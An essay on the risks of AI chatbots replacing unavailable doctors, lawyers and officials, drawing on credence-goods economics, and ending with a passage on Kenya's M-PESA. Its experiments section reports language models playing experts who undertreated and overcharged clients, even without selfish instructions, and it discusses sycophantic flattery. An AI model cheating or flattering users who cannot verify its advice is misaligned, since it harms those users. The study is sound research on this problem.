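# Safety risks when AI advisers stand in for absent doctors, lawyers and officials

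## What doctors, lawyers and officials provide besides advice

An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that a person consults about their own medical, legal or administrative problem. Some people consult one to prepare for an appointment. Others do so because they can't reach or afford a doctor, lawyer or official, and the AI's answer may be the only expert help they get. For example, a parent whose child has had a fever for three days might live more than a day's travel from the nearest doctor. The parent types the symptoms into a chatbot and gets an answer within seconds, quite possibly a good one. A clinic would have given advice too, but it would also have provided a blood test, a prescription, a note in the child's file and someone to answer for mistakes.

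The chatbot runs on a large language model. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text until it predicts well how a piece of text continues, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It composes each reply a fragment at a time from patterns in its training text and what the user has typed, so its only information about this child is what arrives through the phone. The quality of its replies also varies with language. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) point out in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, and that models often lack accuracy in languages spoken mainly in poorer countries.

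### What comes with the advice

At a working clinic, a clinician examines the child by counting breaths, feeling the belly and pricking a finger for a malaria test. The clinician can then prescribe a drug or admit the child to a ward. Clinicians need a licence to practise, and they owe patients a duty of loyalty, which means putting the patient's interests ahead of their own. If inadequate treatment does harm, the clinician, an employer or an insurer may be liable, meaning legally required to pay for it. The clinic keeps a record of the visit for the next clinician. Clinicians refer cases that are too hard for them to someone better equipped, and a family with a grievance has a body to complain to.

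Lawyers provide much the same kinds of service as doctors. They examine documents and witnesses, and they can file a claim and speak in court. Officials are less similar because they owe applicants a fair application of the rules rather than the loyalty a lawyer owes a client. Their advice is often the least valuable thing they provide, since someone who needs a birth certificate, for example, needs an official who can issue it.

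Malawi's rules for lawyers show how licensing works. According to the Malawi Law Society's *Licenced legal practitioners* page, a lawyer seeking a first licence must produce a certificate from the High Court and pay a fee, which is 435,000 kwacha for the 2025/26 practice year. Lawyers must renew their licences each year by 31 January, when they lapse, and the public can check whether a lawyer holds one. A suspended lawyer loses the rights and privileges of membership in the society. These rules don't guarantee that a lawyer's advice is correct, but they give the lawyer something to lose. Licensing boards, courts, insurers and supervising clinicians are backstop institutions, which catch, punish or repair bad advice.

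A general chatbot, meaning one that anyone can use and that no clinic, law firm or ministry backs, supplies only some of what doctors, lawyers and officials provide.

| Function | What a working profession supplies | What a general chatbot supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A diagnosis, a legal opinion, an explanation of the rules | Yes, at any hour and at little or no charge |
| Examination | Touch, tests, sight of the original documents | Partly: it can process what the user types, photographs or uploads |
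| Power to act | Prescribing, arguing a case, granting a benefit | Mostly no: it can draft a form, and some versions can submit one online, but it cannot prescribe, represent anyone in court or decide a claim |
| Duty of loyalty | A professional duty to put the client first (for an official, to apply the rules fairly) | No professional duty, though developers can train for loyal conduct |
| Licence | Permission to practise, which a board or court can withdraw | No |
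| Liability | A legal duty to pay for harm from inadequate service, often with insurance behind it | No malpractice cover; what a harmed user could win in court is uncertain |
| Records | A file that the next professional can read | Partly: a chat history, which no clinic or court keeps |
| Referral | A handover to someone who expects the person | Partly: it can name a place to go, but nobody there is expecting the user |
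| Complaints route | A board, an ombudsman or a court with power to investigate | No independent body; usually a feedback button or the company's support desk |

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults and found that 41% of those who had used AI for health questions in the past year had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. The AI adviser's provider (the company that builds or operates it) therefore holds a sort of medical file that whoever treats the patient next does not have. In the same poll, 77% of all adults said they worried about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools.

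The right-hand column describes a chatbot on its own. If the same model runs inside a clinic's record system and a nurse reads its output, the clinic provides most of what the chatbot lacks.

Much AI safety work focuses on what happens inside the model, particularly alignment. An AI adviser is aligned to its user's interests if its answers put what is good for the user, as the user would judge it on reflection, ahead of the provider's revenue, an advertiser's wishes or the user's pleasure at hearing good news. If a developer fully met this demanding standard, a parent asking about a sick child would get honest advice that was not skewed towards a sale, which is valuable. But the child would still have had no blood test or medicine, and an aligned adviser can be wrong about a child nobody has examined. The parent also could not tell an aligned adviser from one that only sounds plausible, which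 is why a duty that outsiders enforce differs from good conduct that the client has to take on trust.

### Distance, price and performance

People can lack a doctor, lawyer or official because none works nearby, or because the local ones charge more than people can pay, don't respond, or do the job badly.

According to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That is one physician for about 3,300 people, compared with one for about 260. People without a doctor may still get care from clinical officers, whom these figures leave out. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and deliver much of the primary care in Kenya and many other countries, often with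 no senior colleague to consult.

Lawyers are about as scarce in Kenya as physicians are across the region. The Star's *Is Kenya over producing law graduates* (2025) gives about 17,000 in active practice for 52 million people, or one for roughly every 3,000. Some people still ask whether Kenya trains too many lawyers, which suggests that a headcount reveals little about who gets help. Lawyers are far scarcer in Malawi, which has 763 licensed lawyers for more than 20 million people, or one for more than 26,000.

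Price is a separate obstacle from distance, and surveys can distinguish the two. *Concerns about inequality and lack of integrity in the courts* (Logan, Verity and Akinocho, 2026) reports on 50,961 interviews by the survey network Afrobarometer in 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025. On average, 53% of respondents thought they could find legal help, 46% thought they could afford it, and 44% thought they could afford the court costs. The gap between finding help and affording it was much wider in Malawi, where 65% thought they could find help but only 28% thought they could afford it, according to the newspaper The Nation's report on the same survey.

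The interviewers also asked where people would go first with a serious complaint against a business or a member of their community. Only 3% named a lawyer and 2% a legal-aid service, while 41% named the police and 22% a traditional leader or traditional court. An AI adviser in these countries is therefore more likely to stand in for a police officer, a chief or a relative than for a lawyer.

Price also keeps people in rich countries from getting professional help. The Legal Services Corporation (2022), which funds legal aid in the United States, explains that Americans facing criminal charges get a lawyer if they cannot afford one, but generally have no such right in civil cases, where they can lose a home or a livelihood. In its most recent survey, low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems.

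Where free services exist, they often lack the capacity to help. The Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* states that the organisations it funds turn away, for lack of resources, 49% of the eligible people who come to them. Malawi's Legal Aid Bureau has 48 licensed lawyers in 22 offices and around 28,000 active cases, according to The Nation's *Legal Aid’s case backlog hits 28 000*. That is more than 550 cases per lawyer, so a client may get little of their lawyer's time. Courts are slow as well. In the survey that Logan and colleagues describe, only 43% of African respondents thought a case they were involved in was likely to end in a reasonable time.

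In medicine, poor care may do more harm than distance from care. Agweyu and colleagues note that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's top band for national income per person) occur among people who had already reached the health system. This suggests that getting people to a professional is not enough. Supplying expertise may not be enough either, because a patient can die in a clinic for lack of a drug, a bed or a correct diagnosis.

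Global estimates of legal need are very large, partly because they combine different kinds of need. *The Principles and Opportunities for People-Centered Justice in Africa* (Adeniran and Mahleka, 2025) cites an estimate that 5.1 billion people lack meaningful access to justice. That figure includes stateless people, people in forced labour, and people without land rights or formal identity. Many of them are waiting for an official to register or protect them, which advice cannot do. The World Justice Project's *The Global Justice Gap* estimates that 1.4 billion people have unmet civil or administrative justice needs, which is a better measure of the need an AI adviser might meet.

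How much protection remains around an AI adviser depends on why the professional is absent. An American tenant who cannot afford a lawyer still has a working court, which may catch a chatbot's mistake, though perhaps too late to save the tenancy. The parent a day's travel from a doctor has no such check. Where professionals are present but serve people badly, the fair comparison for an AI adviser is with the service people actually get, or with no advice at all, rather than with the full bundle in the table.

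### Who turns to AI in these gaps

The largest usage figures come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care. One in four of its more than 800 million regular users asked about health care in a given week, and more than 40 million did so every day. OpenAI has a stake in how readers interpret these figures, because in the same document it asks the US Food and Drug Administration for a clearer regulatory path for consumer AI medical devices, and it supports the request with examples of patients whom ChatGPT helped.

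The document also contains the best-known figure on AI and distance from care. OpenAI counted an average of more than 580,000 health messages a week over four weeks in late 2025 from US "hospital deserts", which it defined as places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general medical or children's hospital. But the document's state-by-state numbers, which OpenAI labels as covering a month, add up to about 555,000, so one of the two labels is probably wrong and the true weekly figure could be a quarter of the one reported. Even if the weekly figure is right, it counts messages rather than people, and a 30-minute drive is much shorter than a day's travel. OpenAI counted about three times as many weekly messages, 1.6 to 1.9 million, about comparing health insurance plans, handling claims and disputing bills, which suggests that paperwork is a bigger reason than remoteness for Americans to consult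 a chatbot.

Independent surveys give a better idea of why people use AI for advice. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. A quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 16% said one reason was that they could not get access to a doctor or other clinician, 14% that they could not pay for a visit, and 21% that a clinician had dismissed or ignored them in the past. These reasons correspond fairly closely to distance, price and performance. Among recent users, 32% of those in households earning under $24,000 cited cost, against 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

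KFF found similar shares a few months later. Among people who used AI for health, 19% called cost a major reason and 18% cited the lack of a regular clinician or an appointment, rising to 38% among users under 30. Most users in both surveys had other reasons, mainly speed and wanting to read up before or after seeing a doctor. But 14% of recent users in Gallup's survey said the AI's answers had led them to skip a visit. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary. The rest are cases of displacement, in which people lose out by using AI instead of a better source they would otherwise have reached.

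Outside rich countries the picture changes, because the places with the fewest professionals also have the fewest chatbot users. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025:

- nearly 25% in high-income countries
- 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries
- 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries
- 0.7% in low-income countries

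These percentages overstate reach in the poorest countries because they count only people who are online. According to a World Bank text on the site eTrade for all, 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27% in low-income ones. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a rough reach of nearly one person in four in rich countries and about one in 500 in the poorest. Cost explains much of the gap. In low-income countries, a mobile package with five gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget, according to Mahler and colleagues.

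The adoption figures are more than a year and a half old and cover a single chatbot. World Bank researchers summarising the company's data through July 2025 noted that use was growing relatively faster in low- and middle-income countries. Developing countries had more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025, but so few people in the poorest countries are online that most of those users must live in middle-income ones. For now, the parent with the feverish child is more likely to be in Kenya than in Malawi. The World Bank expects tools that work by text message or voice call on basic phones to bring expert knowledge to millions more people, including some who have never opened a chatbot and would be missing from any count of ChatGPT users.

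## Why advice that clients cannot check needs outside enforcement

A parent who follows a chatbot's advice about a child's fever often can't tell, even weeks later, whether the advice was good. Most fevers pass, so a child can recover after bad advice, and a serious infection can get worse despite good advice. Economists call a service like this a credence good because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast credence goods with clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge after drinking.

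With credence goods such as medical care, legal advice and car repair, the seller both decides what the buyer needs and supplies it, which creates an opportunity to cheat. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The gap is what one would expect if surgeons operate less readily on patients who can question them, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

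### How medicine made up for what patients cannot check

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1963) described the problem a decade before the term "credence good" existed. He pointed out that patients mostly buy information from a doctor and cannot know its value beforehand, because anyone who knew enough to value it would already have it. Experience doesn't help much either. People who buy bread every day soon learn which baker is good, but few people have the same severe illness often enough to compare doctors.

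Arrow explained the odd customs of medicine by arguing that societies build institutions where markets fail. Patients cannot check a doctor's work, so they look for signs that the doctor is not simply out to make money. American doctors at the time hardly advertised or competed openly on price, and for-profit hospitals held only about 3% of US hospital beds in 1958. Patients expected a doctor's advice about further treatment to be free of self-interest. When a doctor certified an illness for an employer or a court, people expected accuracy to matter more than pleasing the patient.

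Licensing was part of the same arrangement. It limits the number of doctors, which raises their fees, and it stops people with less training from doing simple tasks more cheaply. Some economists thought doctors supported it mainly to protect their incomes. Arrow accepted that doctors benefited but thought the public's demand for guaranteed quality explained licensing better. He also noted that a licence guarantees that a doctor was trained but gives little assurance of how well the doctor works years later, a weakness that matters for any safeguard of this type.

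### What goes wrong without liability or verifiability

Dulleck and Kerschbamer turned these worries into a formal theory. They distinguish three ways in which an expert can cheat a client:

- Undertreatment: the client needs a thorough service and gets a cheap one that doesn't solve the problem.
- Overtreatment: the client needs a cheap service and gets an expensive one whose extra benefit is less than its extra cost.
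- Overcharging: the client needs and gets a cheap service but pays for an expensive one.

In this theory, liability prevents undertreatment because an expert cannot get away with providing a service too weak to solve the client's problem. Verifiability prevents overcharging because the client can confirm which service the expert delivered. Whether experts overtreat depends on which service earns them more.

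Suppose a client's problem is minor with probability 0.7 and serious with probability 0.3, and a cure is worth 100 to the client in both cases. A cheap service costs the adviser 10 to provide and cures only minor problems. A thorough service costs 30 and cures both kinds. Only the adviser can tell which kind of problem the client has.

| What the adviser does | Average cost | Clients cured | Net value per client |
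|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the service to the problem | 16 | 100% | 84 |
| Always gives the thorough service | 30 | 100% | 70 |
| Always gives the cheap service | 10 | 70% | 60 |

Matching the service to the problem is best. It costs 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 on average, which leaves 100 − 16 = 84 for the client and adviser to share. An adviser who always gives the cheap service cures only the minor problems, which leaves 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60.

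Suppose the adviser charges 20 for the cheap service and 40 for the thorough one. Honest work earns a profit of 10 per client, while giving everyone the cheap service and billing them for the thorough one earns 30. Nothing prevents this if clients can't confirm which service they got and can't hold the adviser responsible for a problem left unsolved.

Competition from honest advisers doesn't fix the problem. Clients who expect the cheap service from everyone choose the lowest price, and rivals push that price down to 10. An honest adviser needs an average of 16 per client to break even but cannot prove that the extra 6 buys anything, and so must cut corners too or lose clients. The market settles at 60. The missing 24 comes entirely from the clients with serious problems, who needed the thorough service and didn't get it.

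Liability brings back the 84. An adviser who must cure the client's problem can no longer give the cheap service to a client with a serious problem. The adviser could still claim that every problem is serious, so clients look only at the highest price on the list. Competition then leads advisers to charge everyone a flat 16. Since the adviser receives 16 either way, the cheapest service that works is the most profitable, and it is also the right one.

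Verifiability gets to 84 through the prices advisers set. If clients can see which service they received, an adviser who charges 20 for the cheap service and 40 for the thorough one earns 10 from either and has no reason to choose the wrong one. At 20 and 50, the adviser would earn more from the thorough service and overtreat by recommending it to everyone. At 20 and 35, the adviser would give everyone the cheap one. Clients who understand this go to advisers with equal margins, and competition lowers the prices to cost, which is 10 and 30.

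Verifiability and liability are both weaker in practice than in the example. Verifiability works only if clients know the adviser's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption, and if an adviser who earns the same from either service chooses honestly. Liability requires proof that the service was inadequate, but a repaired car can break down again, or a treated patient fall ill again, for an unrelated reason. The theory also assumes that clients are alike and that they stay with whoever diagnosed them. Still, having either remedy is much better than having none, and people who ask a general chatbot about an illness or an eviction usually have none.

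### Where an AI provider can cut corners

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, experts undertreat clients because thorough work costs more than minimal work. If the two cost the same, an expert gains nothing by supplying the wrong one, and clients get honest service even when experts are not liable for undertreatment and clients cannot verify which service they received. A chatbot's provider pays very little for each additional answer, and a careful answer may cost hardly more than a careless one of the same length. On this theory, AI could remove the cost incentive to undertreat clients.

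Most of the cost of good advice comes before and after the answer. Before releasing a health chatbot, a provider can pay nurses to check its answers in Swahili, test it on rare but dangerous illnesses, and compile a list of clinics that are actually open. Afterwards, it can pay staff to take over urgent cases. Users can't see whether the provider did any of this. A provider that skips all of it saves a lot of money, and its chatbot's answers may read just as well. Skipping this work is still undertreatment, but it affects every user at once.

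Providers also have reasons to keep people talking. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a discussion paper for the European Policy Centre think tank, Goutbeek (2026) argues that companies funded by advertising want users' time and personal details, and that emotional attachment makes it harder for users to leave. Goutbeek describes a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which AI designed to build a relationship increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent AI use reported no measurable gain in well-being but a stronger wish to keep using it. In the terms of the example, this resembles overtreatment that takes up the user's time.

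Flattery can have the same cause. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement and compliments highly. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Arrow's patients relied on a custom that put accuracy ahead of pleasing them, but training that rewards pleasing users pushes a chatbot toward the opposite priority, even if its developers didn't intend it.

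### Advertising and sponsored advice

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would introduce advertising on the free version of ChatGPT. Goutbeek reports that the company committed to labelling advertisements clearly and keeping them separate from ChatGPT's responses. When Goutbeek wrote in April 2026, these limits were promises by the company.

OpenAI's two promises differ in how easily users can check them. Anyone can see whether an advertisement is labelled, but a user who asks which painkiller to buy, or whether a debt-relief company is any good, cannot see whether OpenAI's commercial interests influenced the answer. OpenAI may well keep both promises, and an advertisement beside an honest answer does little harm. But the labelling promise is the only one that users could enforce by noticing a breach and leaving.

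Goutbeek expects commercial pressure to weaken such promises, citing social media as a precedent. Facebook once promised users strong control over their data, and in 2024 its parent company, Meta, earned 99% of its $164.5 billion revenue from advertising. The comparison supports caution more than a prediction. Social networks could let quality slip because leaving meant losing touch with friends, whereas someone who distrusts one chatbot can open another in seconds. Goutbeek answers that attachment to a particular chatbot can keep people from leaving, as friends did on social networks. When OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, users who had bonded with it protested so strongly that the company brought it back within days. Such attachment seems less likely to stop someone with a single question about a benefit form from switching.

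Advertisers could gain a lot from influencing the answers. Goutbeek cites experiments in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences by two to three percentage points, about four times the effect of traditional advertising. These experiments tested political persuasion, and studies have so far found little effect on actual elections. The experiments show that a chatbot can change minds, but not whether a provider would use that ability for a sponsor.

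### Experiments with language models as the expert

Some economists have tested more directly what a language model does when its interests conflict with the client's, by having it play the expert in a credence-goods game. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a game with four experts and four clients. Each client has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and a cure is worth 10 to the client. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the thorough one costs 6. The experts post their prices, and each client either picks an expert or stays out of the market and receives 1.6.

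Erlei recruited Americans online to play the clients for real money. In one set of games, people also played the experts. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, played the experts and was instructed to care only about maximising the expert's payoff. It followed this instruction and gave every client the cheap treatment whenever there was no liability. The human experts could have earned more by doing the same, but only around 30% planned to cheat any clients.

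Clients seem to have anticipated the difference. With no rules, 66% of clients approached a human expert, compared with 44% to 50% who approached Claude. Markets with human experts achieved 61% of the highest possible total income, and those with Claude 37% or 38%. Under liability, about 78% of clients approached the expert, whether human or Claude, and both kinds of market achieved about 84% of the highest possible income.

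In this game, clients did worse with an unregulated AI that served its owner than they would have with no expert at all. Four clients who all stayed out would have received 6.4 between them. In the games with Claude and no rules, the average group of clients ended up with 3.58, and with even less when Erlei gave Claude data from earlier games to learn from. Liability raised the clients' total to at least 7.6, more than they would have received without an expert. Real advice is rarely so one-sided, since a chatbot's provider usually gains something from helping the user, but the result is a counterexample to the claim that any advice is better than none.

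Verifiability helped much less. After seeing data from the games between people, Claude posted prices with equal margins, as the theory recommends, and more clients came, about as many as approached human experts. But Claude gave all of them the cheap treatment, although it earned nothing extra by doing so. The theory had assumed that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating would be honest, which is a reasonable guess about most people but was wrong about a model told to care only about its owner's payoff.

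Models can also cheat without being told to be selfish. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) ran the game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both experts and clients. In single-round games without liability, GPT-5.1 with no stated goal planned to undertreat clients and, where it could, overcharge them. When it was told to maximise the combined payoff of expert and client, the cheating almost disappeared.

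The prompt called the task a game, named the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", and did not mention patients. It also told the model to find a strategy and reminded it that it had no legal duty to solve the client's problem, so the results don't show that a chatbot will shortchange a sick child by default. Both models are also older, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet dating from October 2024 and GPT-5.1 from November 2025. The large effect of one sentence of instruction carries over better to real products, because providers write such instructions for their chatbots and users normally have no way to check them. Neither experiment involved a sponsor, so they don't show how far paid placement would skew a chatbot's advice or whether users would notice.

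### Proposals for loyal AI

If one instruction can make a model serve either its owner or its user, an obvious remedy is to require it to serve the user. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues proposed a standard for this in *AI loyalty* (2020), before chatbots were common. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones obvious, and put the user's interests first. They also want users or auditors to be able to inspect the system's goals, and the system to explain its decisions and protect personal data.

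The model for outside enforcement is fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty that doctors and lawyers owe the people they advise. Aguirre and colleagues think a loyal AI could do better than a human fiduciary because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. That is true of the software, but the company that provides it has revenue to protect and controls how it behaves. A fiduciary duty for AI would therefore have to bind the provider.

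A milder option is to let providers have conflicts of interest as long as they disclose them. Aguirre and colleagues doubt that this would help, because companies would either bury the disclosure in terms of use that nobody reads or show so many notices that people click them away, as they do with privacy pop-ups.

Erlei's experiments suggest that disclosure can work if it is simple and true. In a further set of games, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. When clients could see that goal, they favoured experts who chose the combined payoff, and selfish experts lost business. These markets did better than those with only human experts, even with no liability rule. The gain disappeared when clients couldn't see the goal. Clients in the games could trust what they were told because the experimenter controlled the information. In real life, someone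 has to check that the model actually follows the provider's stated goal, and Erlei notes that disclosure may need regulation behind it to be credible.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that consumer protection agencies could treat hidden conflicts of interest as a deceptive practice, or that courts could read an implied promise of loyalty into the contract with the user, as they read an implied warranty into the sale of a toaster. Legislators could also write a duty of loyalty into law. Goutbeek wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to limit advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support or therapy, and to create a duty of care for AI in emotionally sensitive settings.

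The hardest part is saying what loyalty requires. Taking a kickback for recommending one clinic over another is clearly disloyal, but it is less clear what a loyal chatbot should do for a user who wants reassurance and needs a warning, or whose interests conflict with those of a spouse or child. Aguirre and colleagues concede that "best interest" is difficult to define and measure, and suggest that the law might treat clear disloyalty separately from service that merely falls short of the best possible. This seems sensible, because a regulator can look for payments and hidden instructions without deciding what good advice would have been. But these checks would miss a good deal of bad advice, because a loyal adviser can still be wrong.

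A loyal adviser also needs funding. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that providers earn money from people's use of the assistant, through a subscription or the price of a phone, and never from what it recommends. Subscriptions remove the sponsor, but a provider that needs renewals still has a reason to flatter users. Aguirre and colleagues also worry that loyal assistants would go mainly to people who can pay, and many people who consult an AI instead of a doctor or lawyer do so because they can't afford one. In Erlei and Meub's unregulated markets, GPT-5.1 experts that aimed at the combined payoff treated clients well but lost money doing so. A free, loyal adviser for poor users would probably need government or charity funding.

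### When reputation is enough

The main argument against new duties is that providers already have plenty to lose. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice risks bad publicity and the loss of millions of users to a rival, which is more than most doctors could lose through one mistake. Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves suggest that the need for a good reputation might keep experts honest where liability is weak. Erlei cites supporting evidence from a field experiment on repair services, in which online ratings improved results for customers but the chance to diagnose the fault themselves did not.

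Other theorists have found that reputation can make matters worse. For example, an adviser who fears looking greedy may avoid recommending an expensive treatment that the client needs. The credence-goods game offers a way to test whether reputation helps. Dulleck and colleagues had people play repeated rounds, and in some groups clients could recognise an expert who had treated them before. Erlei and Meub repeated the design over 16 rounds with GPT-5.1 in every role and compared the results. The figures are the share of big problems that experts undertreated.

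| Conditions | Human experts | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor verifiability | 73% | 100% | 6% |
| Reputation only | 64% | 87% | 3% |
| Verifiability only | 53% | 100% | 3% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 13% |

Among people, reputation alone did little. It lowered undertreatment from 73% to 64% and raised the share of possible gains that players achieved from 13% to 14%. When clients could also verify which treatment they had received, reputation lowered undertreatment from 53% to 36% and raised the share of possible gains from 34% to 46%. Clients who know what an expert did can better judge whether to return, so reputation seems to work better as an addition to verifiability than as a replacement for it.

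When GPT-5.1 played the experts, reputation had little effect on cheating and verifiability had almost none. This was partly because the clients, also copies of GPT-5.1, chose experts mainly by price and did not punish those who had cheated them. Competition lowered prices, but the cheating continued. Human users might be harder to fool, but they also tend to choose digital services by price and convenience, which is why Aguirre and colleagues think market pressure is "unlikely to suffice on its own".

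Erlei and Meub also report contradictory effects of reputation on incomes. With reputation, clients of openly selfish experts earned much less, while clients of experts with no stated goal earned more. These figures are weak evidence. If half of all problems are big and experts undertreat them all, a market can earn at most 12 per round on average, yet the selfish experts' markets without reputation averaged about 15. Those clients probably happened to have fewer big problems than the design intended, which would distort any comparison of incomes.

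Even the human results may overstate how well reputation works, because clients in the game find out after each round whether their problem is solved. Some AI advice gives similar feedback. A person who asks how to fill in a passport form learns within weeks whether the office accepted it, and a chatbot that often got such forms wrong would soon get a bad reputation. Medical advice gives much weaker feedback. Suppose one feverish child in a hundred has a dangerous infection, and a chatbot tells every parent that the fever will pass. Ninety-nine parents would find that it was right, so its ratings would be excellent. The other parent might never learn that a better adviser would have sent them to a hospital.

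Second opinions could help, and AI makes them almost free. The patients Arrow described had to pay another doctor, but a parent with a phone can ask three chatbots the same question in five minutes. If the answers differ, the parent learns that the matter is uncertain, but not which answer to trust. Agreement among the chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement among three doctors who have each examined the child, because the chatbots rely on the same description from the parent and may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

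Reputation is more likely to work when it comes from people who can judge the advice. A tester can send the same hundred dangerous cases to every major chatbot and publish the results, which nobody could do with every doctor in a country. Goutbeek proposes such independent assessments for AI companions, modelled on the European crash-test programme for new cars. The tests would give users some of the information they cannot gather themselves, without licensing or lawsuits. But a car that passed a crash test stays much the same for years, while a provider can change a chatbot's model or instructions overnight. Testers would therefore have to keep repeating their work, and someone would have to keep paying them.

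## Mobile money as a substitute for absent banks

Mobile money lets people store money in an account tied to their phone number and send it to other phones, without a bank account. Like AI advisers, it served people by phone in places where the usual institution was out of reach. The best-known service is Kenya's M-PESA. The phone company Safaricom launched it in March 2007, when Kenya had about five cash machines for every 100,000 adults, according to *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* (Gubbins, 2017). Many people who wanted to support relatives in distant villages had to carry the cash themselves or give it to someone making the trip.

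M-PESA began with a British government grant of £1 million to the phone company Vodafone. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere recount in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* that the original plan was to offer small loans, but most customers were more interested in sending money.

### How a transfer works

Suppose a man in Nairobi wants to send 2,000 shillings to his mother in a village. Both have M-PESA accounts, which require only a phone number and an identity document to open.

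1. He gives the cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who has already bought a stock of electronic money. The agent moves 2,000 shillings of it into his account, and a text message confirms his new balance.
2. He enters his mother's number, the amount and his secret PIN on his phone. The system moves the money to her account, charges him a fee and sends both of them a text message.
3. She visits an agent near her home and enters the agent's number, the amount and her own PIN. Once the agent's phone confirms that the electronic money has arrived, the agent gives her the cash.

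All this works on nearly any phone, without internet access. Customers need to trust an agent only for the minute or so before a text message arrives, and they can see straight away if the money is missing.

### What M-PESA replaced

M-PESA replaced bank branches more than it replaced banks. A trust company separate from Safaricom, which runs M-PESA, holds customers' cash at ordinary commercial banks, so if Safaricom failed, its creditors could not claim the money.

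| Bank function | Who performs it in M-PESA | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping money safe | A trust, with accounts at commercial banks | Separation from Safaricom's own money |
| Taking in and paying out cash | Agents | The customer's PIN, text confirmations and prices that Safaricom sets |
| Sending money | Safaricom's network | A record of every transaction |
| Lending | Partner banks, since 2012 | The bank's own supervision |

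Supervision developed more slowly than the service. In 2007 no Kenyan law clearly covered a phone company that took in the public's money, so the Central Bank of Kenya allowed M-PESA to launch by issuing a letter of no objection. M-PESA then operated for four years without a dedicated law, though with the central bank's knowledge and with customers' money held in trust. The National Payment System Act of 2011 gave the central bank formal powers over payment companies, and regulations in 2014 added detailed rules on trust accounts, agents and complaints.

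Providers also have their own rules for agents. In Ghana, agents are supposed to have permanent premises, starting capital of 4,000 cedis (about $780) and official training, as Annan (2023) explains in *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*. They must charge the provider's prices, and they earn a commission on sales. But providers sometimes relax the entry requirements, and they have little oversight of what agents do in rural shops.

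### Whether M-PESA reduced poverty

The most influential study, *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016), estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2% of the country's total, out of extreme poverty. It defined extreme poverty as living on less than $1.25 per person a day.

M-PESA's users tended to be richer and better educated than other Kenyans, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. Suri and Jack instead counted how many new agents had opened within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010. They argue that Safaricom was approving agents too quickly in those years to choose locations by local demand, which would make the growth in agents close to random. They then compared how 1,593 households were doing in 2014.

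Household consumption per person was about 1.2% higher for each additional agent nearby, or 3.1% higher if a woman headed the household. Female-headed households that had gained six agents consumed about 18.5% more per person than those that had gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9 percentage points lower. Suri and Jack also estimated that M-PESA led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation.

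In the same paper, however, Suri and Jack found no overall effect on the change in each household's consumption since 2008. Consumption grew in female-headed households near new agents and, if anything, fell in male-headed ones. Gubbins suggests that M-PESA may have helped better-off households send money to poorer ones. That would benefit a single mother with no other safety net, but it is different from making the country richer.

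Bateman and colleagues reject Suri and Jack's study almost entirely. They object that it has no control group, but the 55% of households with no growth in mobile money agents nearby served as a comparison. They also suspect that agents moved to places that were already prospering. Suri and Jack tested for this and found that agent growth was unrelated to earlier consumption, although Gubbins noticed that it was related to how many people already had bank accounts.

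Some of their other objections are harder to answer. New traders may have taken customers from existing ones. If those existing traders were in the comparison group, their losses would exaggerate M-PESA's benefits. A household can also consume more by borrowing, and the study didn't subtract debt. More than a third of the households outside Nairobi dropped out over the six years, and the final sample excluded Nairobi and the remote north. The national figure of 194,000 is therefore much less certain than the finding that female-headed households benefited.

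### Whether it led to bank loans

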